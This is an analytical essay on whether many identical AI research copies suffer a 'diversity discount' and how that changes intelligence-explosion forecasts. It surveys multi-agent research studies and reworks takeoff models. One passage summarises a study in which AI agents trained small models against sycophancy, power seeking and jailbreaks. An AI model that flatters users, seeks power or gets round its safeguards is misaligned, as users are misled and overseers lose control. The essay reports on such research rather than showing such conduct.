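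An example with invented numbers shows how averaging taste can give the wrong answer. Suppose the true values of a set of research proposals follow a normal distribution, and so do the errors in rating them. A person's errors are typically twice as large as the real differences between proposals, while a copy's are 1.5 times as large. If one person chooses the proposal they rate highest, the company gets 45% of the gain that perfect judgment would bring. If one copy chooses, the company gets 55%. Ten people who average their ratings get 75% if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, but a million copies who do the same get only 69% if the correlation between theirs is 0.5. The AI Futures Model would still rate the copies as the better workforce, because each copy has better judgment than each person.

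Experiments can correct a shared mistake, so the harm depends on how quickly the results expose it. A TasteVal task gives its Researcher clear feedback after each experiment, but the choice of what to measure is harder to check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses this difference to separate two kinds of taste: judging which small-scale results will hold up in large training runs, and judging whether the measured results reflect what researchers actually want. If both improve at Kokotajlo's rate, AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027. If the second, harder-to-check kind improves a sixth as fast, this happens in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but copies with the same bias could do the most damage in this second kind of judgment, because neither their colleagues nor their experiments would readily correct the bias.

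### When better copies aren't enough

In the AI Futures Model, superhuman taste can keep raising the value of all experiments without being limited by other kinds of work, at least until taste reaches its own maximum. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, becoming better than any human at choosing research directions only increases efficiency on that one task, and a surplus there can't fully make up for a shortage elsewhere.

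Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. As the level of software A rises, the share that only humans can do shrinks:

1 − f = A^(−μ)

The company also has a fixed amount of computing power for running AI researchers. As efficiency improves, this computing power can do the work of more human researchers, and that number grows in proportion to A^η. The exponent μ describes how quickly progress expands what AI can do, and η describes how quickly progress increases the work AI does on the same chips.

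Both have to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people can't keep up with the tasks that AI can't do. Even with unlimited AI labor on the other tasks, L human researchers could produce no more research effort than

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, reducing the human-only share to a tenth raises this ceiling about 370-fold. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more of them.

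A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

| | Returns | Central estimate | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | λη/β | 1.07 | 56% |
| Capability | λμ/[(1 − σ)β] | 3.45 | 85% |
| Both | The lower of the two | 1.07 | 49% |

The efficiency estimate is the ratio of two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that each year the same computing power does about 2.5 times as much work on a fixed set of tasks, while the staff of leading labs grows about 2.4-fold.

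Tadepalli measures capability with METR's data on the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still requires humans. The 60% estimate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the 95% interval for capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22.

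The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs vary over ranges based on published evidence. As Tadepalli points out, it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. It is also the hardest to measure, and estimates of its growth differ by more than a factor of ten.

In this model, smarter AIs still face the penalty, because λ appears in both conditions. The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that it could fall below 1 if λ is even slightly lower for copies than for people. Similarity could also slow the growth of f. If a task requires an independent check of the AI's work, another copy that overlooks the same errors can't provide it, however skilled it is at everything else. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company short of chips would gain from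 better taste.

### Faster thinking still waits for results

A faster copy keeps track of what it has already tried, which is a good reason not to apply the duplication penalty to speed. But it still has the same blind spots as a slower copy, and thinking for longer won't necessarily reveal them.

A faster-thinking AI researcher also has to wait for its experiments. A TasteVal run that uses both time limits in full spends 40 of its 120 hours running experiments on the chip, so instant thinking and coding could make it at most three times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run, unlike a larger cluster, allows more rounds of learning from results.

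Extra thinking can make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results would make it abandon an experiment. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, but the 95% interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

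If a copy could predict a result accurately enough, it wouldn't have to run the experiment. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the highest that random variation allows. On the current trend, the best models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

Even AI researchers that can predict the results of most of their experiments can't become smarter until the next model finishes training. The August update to the AI Futures Model added this delay, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

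## How alike is the work of many AI agents, and how does progress grow with their number?

No one seems to have measured the diversity discount directly. That would require comparing the progress of copies of one model with that of an equal number of equally able human researchers on the same problem. Researchers have instead measured how similar the ideas of many AI agents are, and how much more progress agents make as their number grows. Similarity alone doesn't show how much progress a team loses. If a problem has only one good solution, the team loses little when all its members converge on it.

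### Do models keep having the same ideas?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can now propose scientific hypotheses that are about as varied as those of people. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent preprints and invited the preprints' authors to rate them; 6,749 scientists took part. Models without a reasoning step converged on similar hypotheses, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were indistinguishable in diversity from those of the human authors.

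This result is good news for automated research, but it measures only similarity. Every model was also far less likely than the human authors to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. A set of AI hypotheses can therefore be as varied as a human set and still leave out a whole type of answer, and running more copies of the same model would not add it.

Mixing different models may add less variety than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered the same open-ended requests 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own kind of answer.

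Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this line of work shows. The best-known example from that work is that models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time fall into just two clusters, but four different analyses contradicted this. The original comparison also used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, so part of the measured similarity arises simply because the models were answering the same question. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Similarity scores for research ideas could have the same problem, since any two proposals for making training more efficient will have a lot in common.

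The most relevant result for copies that don't communicate comes from a study of product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ideas were much less diverse when separate sessions produced one idea each than when a single session produced several and the model could see its earlier ideas. Giving the model different personas and constraints made its ideas significantly more diverse, and this requires only a change to the prompt. People working without AI still had the most diverse ideas. These scores, too, measure how similar the ideas are, not whether the additional ones are good.

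### Giving AI researchers different starting points

Two studies from Anthropic tested whether different starting points help a team of AI researchers, and they got opposite results.

In the earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents shared their findings and code. One team received no particular directions. In the other, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) or thinking about reweighting the training data. Anthropic says this was meant to stop the agents from pursuing nearly identical ideas.

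The team with different starting points improved faster and finished with a higher score. It reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in total, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning earlier methods. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This study measures both similarity and lost progress. Adding variety required only a sentence or so in each prompt. But there was only one team of each kind, so the difference could be partly luck.

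In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues gave the agents more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the agents made much less progress. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and the agents used computing power on ideas that they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad results.

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models. The agents converged strongly on similar methods. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another.

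Chen and colleagues then tested different starting points on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents all started from the same human idea, and teams whose agents each started from a different one, with seven runs of each. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. Teams with five different ideas searched more broadly at first, with a spread equivalent to using 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were down to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

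The five human ideas didn't improve the final scores either. Teams without any human idea scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The ideas were also expensive. At $150 an hour and up to eight hours per idea, five could cost $6,000, while running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 in model use, not counting the chips for experiments.

The agents may have converged because some methods were much better than others. When Chen and colleagues limited one team to ordinary supervised training on sycophancy, its best method achieved only 4.5% of the possible improvement, compared with 26.4% for an unrestricted team. On two of the other behaviors, agents switched to a different family of methods once that family started to work better. Across all ten behaviors, teams that explored more broadly didn't score higher.

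However, there is some evidence that the agents overlooked good methods. Chen and colleagues ran two more teams that could test only ideas that another AI model rated as surprising enough. On sycophancy, the restricted team's winning method beat the unrestricted team's on the benchmarks but did worse in a broader safety audit. On power seeking, the restricted team's winning method matched the unrestricted team's on the benchmarks and was much safer in the audit. Each rejected proposal used up one round of the agent's work but did not change the computing power available for each tested method.

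It's hard to say which study is the better guide. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison seven times, but only for one behavior, and all their agents read the same literature survey before they started. Human researchers who had read that survey might have converged too, in which case not all of this loss would count towards the diversity discount. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with no published method that worked well, so their agents may have had more to gain from trying different approaches.

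*FML-bench* (2025) adds weaker evidence that variety helps. Two research systems, TheAIScientist and AIDE, scored 24.7 and 23.5 for the diversity of what they tried, compared with 8.8 for Claude Code, and both performed better overall. But the systems differ in many other ways, so variety may not be the reason.

### Communities that rely on one AI

Simulations can show how convergence might slow progress over many rounds of research. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, simulates 100 scientists, each with 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a scientist who changes one choice at a time can get stuck with a solution that no single change improves, even though better ones exist. The scientists experiment at random, copy better solutions from their neighbors,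 or ask an AI. The AI picks one of the ten best solutions in the community and suggests four of its choices, which the scientist adopts only if they help.

O'Brien and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Communities that used this AI improved quickly at first, but soon became more alike than communities without it and settled on worse solutions. An AI that tailored its advice to each scientist did better when scientists used it rarely, but led to the same problem when they used it often. With frequent use, the best community was one where only half the scientists had access to the AI.

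This simulation measures lost progress, but the size of the loss depends on an invented problem. The AI also only spreads existing ideas, so it is more like a leaderboard that every agent copies from than a workforce with identical weights.

Human scientists who use AI show signs of a similar narrowing. According to the University of Chicago, a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, but that AI adoption reduces the range of topics studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%. This is only indirect evidence about AI copies. The scientists moved towards subjects with plenty of data, and a narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean less progress.

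### How much further do larger teams get?

The most extensive data on team size come from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 12 automatically scored tasks and usually 12 hours to work on them. Some copies worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. Each task had about 100 solo runs and ten team runs. The table shows the average score of a single agent or team, and the expected best score of several.

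| Task | 1 agent | 10 separate agents | One team of ten | 100 separate agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up an image model (times faster) | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Completing a formal proof (% of gaps filled) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying items in a network (points out of 100) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Speeding up a language model's output (tokens per millisecond) | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

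Adding more agents that worked separately soon brought little further gain. Across the tasks, 50 separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 did. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Sharing didn't help on the last task in the table, where almost every attempt failed and there was little to share.

Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four, scores were lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents readily copied each other, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but can make a large one settle on one approach too early. Splitting the agents into separate teams was therefore a way to add variety deliberately without using more agents. The evidence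 on large teams is thin, though, with only one or two runs of 100 agents per task. The forum index also stopped listing every post once teams got that large, so a better forum might have helped.

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

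More attempts help only to the extent that their results differ. If copies become so alike that σ halves, the gain from running many of them also halves. Stronger models may have this problem. GPT-5.6-sol, one such model, scored well, but its scores varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. Its copies may still have had different ideas, since different ideas can lead to equal scores.

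Communication helped even more in Park, Kontonis and colleagues' *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents play 25 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Each agent on a team had to choose a different approach. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing clearly better results, and had to keep some variation of its own. Teams of three solved as many games as 13 separate agents, and teams of five matched 33 separate agents. In one game, all 64 separate attempts failed, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

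Teams of five solved only 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for five separate agents, and all of the teams' successes came from four games. The teams generated nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching their results with more separate agents would have taken four to five times as many tokens as the teams used. The design combines communication with deliberate variety, so the gain isn't due to variety alone. On a set of computer tasks where the agents couldn't reliably tell whether they were making progress, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts.

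*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of agents and the time they had. The agents, based on Gemini 3.0 Pro, entered 30 past machine learning competitions, with three runs each. The table gives their average percentile rank among the competitors, with standard errors of about 3.5 points.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
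| 4, building on each other's results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, building on each other's results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, working separately | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 72 hours, eight agents working separately were barely ahead of one. Agents that built on each other's results did much better, but after the first few hours, groups of four and eight did not clearly differ.

### What exponent do these results imply?

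None of these studies estimates λ, but some of them contain enough data for a rough calculation. In the standard equation, the level that a workforce of constant size reaches depends only on N^λ multiplied by the time it works. If N agents get as far in t hours as one agent gets in T hours, then

N^λ = T / t

This comparison works with any score, and it doesn't require knowing how quickly ideas get harder to find, because both sides have reached the same point.

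In *AIRA2*, eight agents reached the 59.9th percentile in three hours. According to the curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted, one agent would need about 36 hours, or 12 times as long. That makes λ about 1.2, so eight agents were more than eight times as productive as one. But the small difference between the scores of eight agents and four after 24 hours implies a λ of only about 0.2. Neither number is reliable, because the standard errors are large.

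Wang and colleagues' network classification task also implies a λ above 1 for very small numbers of agents, because doubling the number of agents helped far more than doubling the time. An average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6 after six hours.

Using a λ of 1.2 in a takeoff model on this basis would be a mistake. The values are high mostly because a single agent quickly gets stuck, which makes a fresh attempt valuable. In the standard equation, a lone researcher keeps making progress, but these agents hardly did. Results from increasing the number of agents from one to eight are also weak evidence about increasing it from ten thousand to ten million.

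The results for 100 agents cover a wider range, but the published scores mostly don't show how long a single agent would need to catch up. We then have to assume a value for idea difficulty, β. Speeding up the image model is a convenient example because its score is a measure of software efficiency. One agent made the model 3.6 times as fast, and ten teams of ten made it 8.3 times as fast. The same two results imply very different exponents:

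| Assumed β | Implied λ from 1 to 100 agents |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.38 |

If β is 0.25, as Davidson and Houlden's central values imply, λ is far below their 0.6. To get 0.6 from these results, β would have to be more than 3. It could be that high for this task, because a program can only get so fast on a given chip and the last improvements may be extremely hard to find. But AI research as a whole has much more room for improvement.

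On the formal proof task, the exponent λ appears to fall as the workforce grows. If every gap in the proof counts as the same amount of progress, going from one agent to a team of ten implies a λ of 0.82, and going from one team to ten teams implies 0.37. For separate agents, the values are 0.54 and 0.19. These numbers may be too low, because Wang and colleagues kept only the best proof, whereas a company would presumably combine the gaps that different teams had filled.

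Wang and colleagues' formula also implies that the exponent falls as the number of attempts grows. If progress is the gain over an average attempt, the exponent for N independent attempts is 1/(2 ln N), which is 0.11 at 100 attempts and 0.04 at a million. A company could do better by starting each round of research from the previous round's best result, but the gain within each round would still grow very slowly with the number of copies.

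All of these exponents include the effects of both extra labor and extra computing power. Each additional agent in *AIRA2* came with its own chip, and the agents speeding up the image model each had a chip for testing their programs. That makes the exponents roughly comparable to the 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's main equations, which also covers both labor and computing power. Extra copies would help less if the supply of chips were fixed. The results also don't show how much is lost to similar ideas rather than to other causes, because every team consisted of copies of the same model.

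### The experiments Trammell proposes

Trammell wrote in July 2026 that how well AI research can be divided up "has barely been studied". Trammell suggests testing larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period on a well-defined problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Wang and colleagues have since done something similar for other tasks, but there seems to be no published NanoGPT study that varies the number of agents.

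Such an experiment would show how steeply progress rises with the number of agents, which is related to λ, and where it levels off, which is Trammell's ceiling. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the ceiling. Trammell warns that the design has to separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem, which isn't possible with the image model results. Letting a single agent or a small team run for much longer would help, because researchers could then compare times instead of relying on the assumption about β.

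The NanoGPT speedrun has the advantage that many people have already worked on it. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. It proposes measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. METR's other 2026 study of the speedrun compares agents' contributions with human progress over time. Neither comparison alone gives a diversity discount, because agents and people differ in skill and cost as well as variety.

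Trammell's other proposal, which needs no new agents, is to go through the history of improvements to NanoGPT and find out which depend on each other. Suppose that 20 improvements each make training 5% faster, and each works just as well without the others. Twenty teams could then have found them at the same time and made training about 2.7 times as fast in a single round. If each improvement instead works only once the previous one is in place, finding them would take 20 rounds however many teams there are. This analysis would show how much of the work has to happen in order, but not how often copies would have found the same improvement twice.

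## How much do different discounts change the forecast acceleration?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast is a good one for trying out a diversity discount because they publish their equations and central values. In 57% of Forethought's simulations, better software alone produces at least three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and in 18% it produces ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to about 60% and 20%, and warn that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before it takes over completely, the figures are 59% and 32%.

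They didn't run any simulations with a discount for similar copies. The results below come from new calculations that add such a discount to their equations.

### Three discounts in the same equations

The central values are 0.6 for the parallelization exponent (λ), 0.5 for the labor weight (α) and 0.25 for idea difficulty (β).

Suppose first that each copy counts as a tenth of a human researcher, however many copies there are. The number of copies affects progress with an exponent λα of 0.3, so progress runs at about half its undiscounted speed (0.1^0.3). If each copy counts as half a researcher, progress runs at 81% of its undiscounted speed. The returns to research (r) stay at 1.2 in both cases, so the explosion has the same shape but takes longer.

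A lower exponent for copies changes the shape as well. If λ is 0.6 for people but 0.4 for copies:

1. Thirty times as many researchers multiply progress by 30^(0.4 × 0.5), or 2.0, instead of 2.8.
2. Thirty times the thinking speed still multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, so the starting speed-up is about 11 instead of 15.
3. The returns to research are 0.4 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.8.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(0.25 − 0.2), or 1.04, times as long as the last.

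| λ for copies | Starting speed-up | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.07 |

These figures assume that copies and people are equally productive at the size of the original human workforce, and that the lower exponent applies only to growth beyond that size. If copies and people were equally productive at some other size, the starting speed-up would change but r would not.

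A few percent per doubling adds up over the dozens of doublings in the forecast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled four times a year and has contributed half of all AI progress, with more computing power contributing the rest. With hardware fixed, a year's worth of overall progress therefore takes eight doublings of software, and three years' worth takes 24. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. In their median estimate, those limits are 11 years' worth of progress away, or 88 doublings.

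The next table shows a single run that uses all their median values. The run starts from the median speed-up of 8, rather than 15, and lowers it by the same proportion as in the calculations above.

| Discount | Starting speed-up | Initial r | Progress in the first year | Time for three years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 1.2 | 4.4 years' worth | 7 months |
| Each copy counts as half a researcher | 6.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 9 months |
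| Each copy counts as a tenth | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 15 months |
| λ = 0.5 for copies | 6.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 13 months |
| λ = 0.4 for copies | 5.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 25 months |
| λ = 0.3 for copies | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 50 months |

Crossing the threshold at r = 1 affects first-year progress less than one might expect. With λ at 0.5, progress no longer accelerates by itself, yet the company still makes almost three years' worth of progress in the first year, mostly because of the initial jump from automation. Counting each copy as a tenth of a researcher leaves r unchanged but delays the three-year mark slightly more than setting λ to 0.5 does. The value of r matters much more for later progress. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces first-year progress by a bit less than half, but almost quadruples the time needed to make three years' worth of progress.

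The effect of a ceiling on the number of useful copies depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose that half of each software improvement, in the model's units, goes into more copies, and the other half into faster or better ones. If the company can't use any more copies than it has at the start, only the gains in speed and quality keep helping, and r drops to 0.6. The starting speed-up stays at 8, and three years' worth of progress takes 30 months. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting workforce, the copies don't reach it until software has doubled 20 times, which takes about six months. The ceiling then adds only about a week to the time needed for three years' worth of progress.

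### Why the published tests miss this

Davidson and Houlden allow for a harsher penalty on parallel work. They draw p, their name for λα, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, which includes the 0.2 that a λ of 0.4 would imply. But their forecast doesn't cover the diversity discount, because they draw r separately.

In terms of p and r, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. When r is close to 1, the part in brackets is close to zero, and p hardly matters. In the median run, moving p across its entire published range while holding r at 1.2 changes the time for three years' worth of progress from about eight months to six. Davidson and Houlden describe p as less important than their other parameters, and in this kind of test it is.

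But if idea difficulty stays at 0.25, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.15 also lowers r to 0.6. Three years' worth of progress then takes 30 months instead of eight, even if the starting speed-up stays the same.

When r is below 1, the published test can have the wrong sign, so that a harsher penalty on parallel work makes the forecast faster. At r = 0.6, each doubling initially takes 15% longer than the last if p is 0.3, but only 7% longer if p is 0.15. This follows correctly from holding r fixed. A lower p then means that extra researchers help less, but also that ideas become harder to find at a slower rate, and the second effect is larger when r is below 1. About 42% of Davidson and Houlden's draws of r are below 1.

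Drawing the parameters separately suits uncertainty about past human research, but a user testing the diversity discount in Forethought's online tool should lower p and r by the same proportion, along with the starting speed-up. For a λ of 0.4, the median settings would become 0.2 for p, 0.8 for r and 5.7 for the speed-up.

Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis also doesn't show how much the discount changes the forecast, because λ isn't one of its six inputs. The analysis measures how much of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion would disappear if we knew each input exactly. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45%, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. Tadepalli estimates the returns from past growth rates, which already reflect the penalty on human researchers, and doesn't test a different penalty for AI researchers.

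There seem to be no published runs of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that change only its penalty on parallel coding. Its equation for experiment throughput allows a rough check, again with equal weight on labor and compute. With the same chips, 30 times as much coding labor raises throughput 2.2-fold at the model's parallel-coding exponent of about 0.5, and 1.6-fold at 0.3. A thousandfold increase in coding labor raises throughput 4.5-fold and 2.6-fold, respectively. The lower exponent reduces throughput substantially, but the model multiplies throughput by research taste, which the coding penalty doesn't affect.

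### How much lower could the exponent be?

Since r is proportional to λ, the exponent for copies can be lower than the human one by a fraction of up to 1 − 1/r before progress stops accelerating by itself. Tadepalli also lists Ho and Whitfill's (2025) separate estimates of r for language models and computer vision.

| Source of the estimate | r | How much lower λ can be for copies before r reaches 1 |
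|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 47% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | 28% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 21% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 17% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 7% |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | 0.83 | Already below 1 |

The 7% margin is much smaller than the uncertainty about λ. If the human exponent is 0.6, an exponent of 0.56 for copies would bring Tadepalli's central estimate down to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's gradual variant uses a median r of 1.7, which would have to fall by about 41% to reach the threshold.

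In Tadepalli's model, the discount would mainly affect efficiency, the weaker of the two conditions for an explosion. A penalty that applies only to AI labor doesn't directly change the capability condition. Even if the lower exponent applied to all research, the central capability estimate of 3.45 would stay above 1 until the exponent fell by 71%.

The central estimates are very uncertain, so the next table shows how the same discounts change the share of each model's range that is above 1. The figures for Davidson and Houlden come from their distribution for r, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes between 0.4 and 3.6. The figures for Tadepalli are approximate because they are calculated as if the simulated efficiency returns were log-normal.

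| λ for copies compared with people | Davidson and Houlden, r above 1 | Tadepalli, efficiency returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 58% | 56% |
| One sixth lower | 50% | 40% |
| One third lower | 40% | 22% |
| Half | 27% | 8% |

The discount matters more for Tadepalli's estimates because they are more concentrated around 1. For Davidson and Houlden, even halving the exponent leaves more than a quarter of the range above the threshold. A large diversity discount would therefore make a self-sustaining explosion less likely without ruling it out. If better coordination or constant ability gave copies a higher exponent than people, these probabilities would rise. For example, an exponent one sixth higher would raise Davidson and Houlden's probability from 58% to about 65%.

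### Better copies and scarce chips

Apart from the ceiling example, the results so far treat every software improvement as extra copies. This is the harshest assumption, because the discount may not apply to gains in speed and capability. The next table shows r when a given share of each improvement, measured in the model's units, is exempt from the discount.

| Discount on extra copies | Nothing escapes | Half escapes | Four fifths escape |
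|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Extra copies add nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

If half of each improvement escapes the λ discount, three years' worth of progress arrives after about 16 months instead of 25 when λ is 0.4 for copies. If four fifths escape, progress still accelerates at first even at λ = 0.3. The λ discount therefore matters less, at least for r, if most of the gains come from smarter AI. Under the fixed discount, however, a workforce that starts at half speed stays at half speed unless something else makes up for it.

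When experiment compute is scarce, the discount can have almost no effect on the speed-up. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the initial increase in effective research labor from 231-fold to 83-fold. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, this cuts the speed-up from 15 to 9. But if labor and compute are strict bottlenecks for each other, with a substitution parameter (ρ) of −1, the speed-up is 1.99 when λ is 0.6 and 1.98 when λ is 0.3.

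That doesn't make an explosion more likely under the forecast, because the speed-up is only twofold either way. The discount matters most if thinking can largely replace experiments and most of the extra thinking comes from more copies. Under those conditions, a company would also gain most from running millions of copies.

### Can Anthropic's recent acceleration reveal the discount?

AI is already speeding up AI research, so the forecasts no longer have to rely entirely on historical human research. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

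The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

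To find the discount, one would have to know how much effective research labor the AI provides and how many copies it takes to provide it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough estimate of the first quantity. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation goes backwards from the result:

1. Overall progress is about twice as fast. Since it also depends on training compute, software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because it is unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused.
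2. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, labor must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's guess for the current uplift is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, not like each becoming a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold uplift as help worth as much to the company as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes. Because uplift in this sense measures speed, Cotra's estimate includes no penalty for parallel work.

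The penalty matters again when we calculate how many extra researchers would provide the same uplift. At λ = 0.6, making everyone ten times as fast has the same effect as having 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, times as many equally able researchers. At λ = 0.4, it takes about 316 times as many. METR's public figures are consistent with both values of λ because they don't include the number of copies that did useful research. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this acceleration by hiring more people, no matter how many.

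Even a precise count wouldn't be enough to determine λ, because today's copies are faster than people, better at some research tasks and much worse at others. If 316 copies provided a tenfold uplift, λ might be 0.4 because the copies all think alike, or it might be 0.6 with each copy worth about a seventh of a human researcher.

The first quantity is uncertain too. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that Anthropic had good reason to give its accelerated researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

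labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

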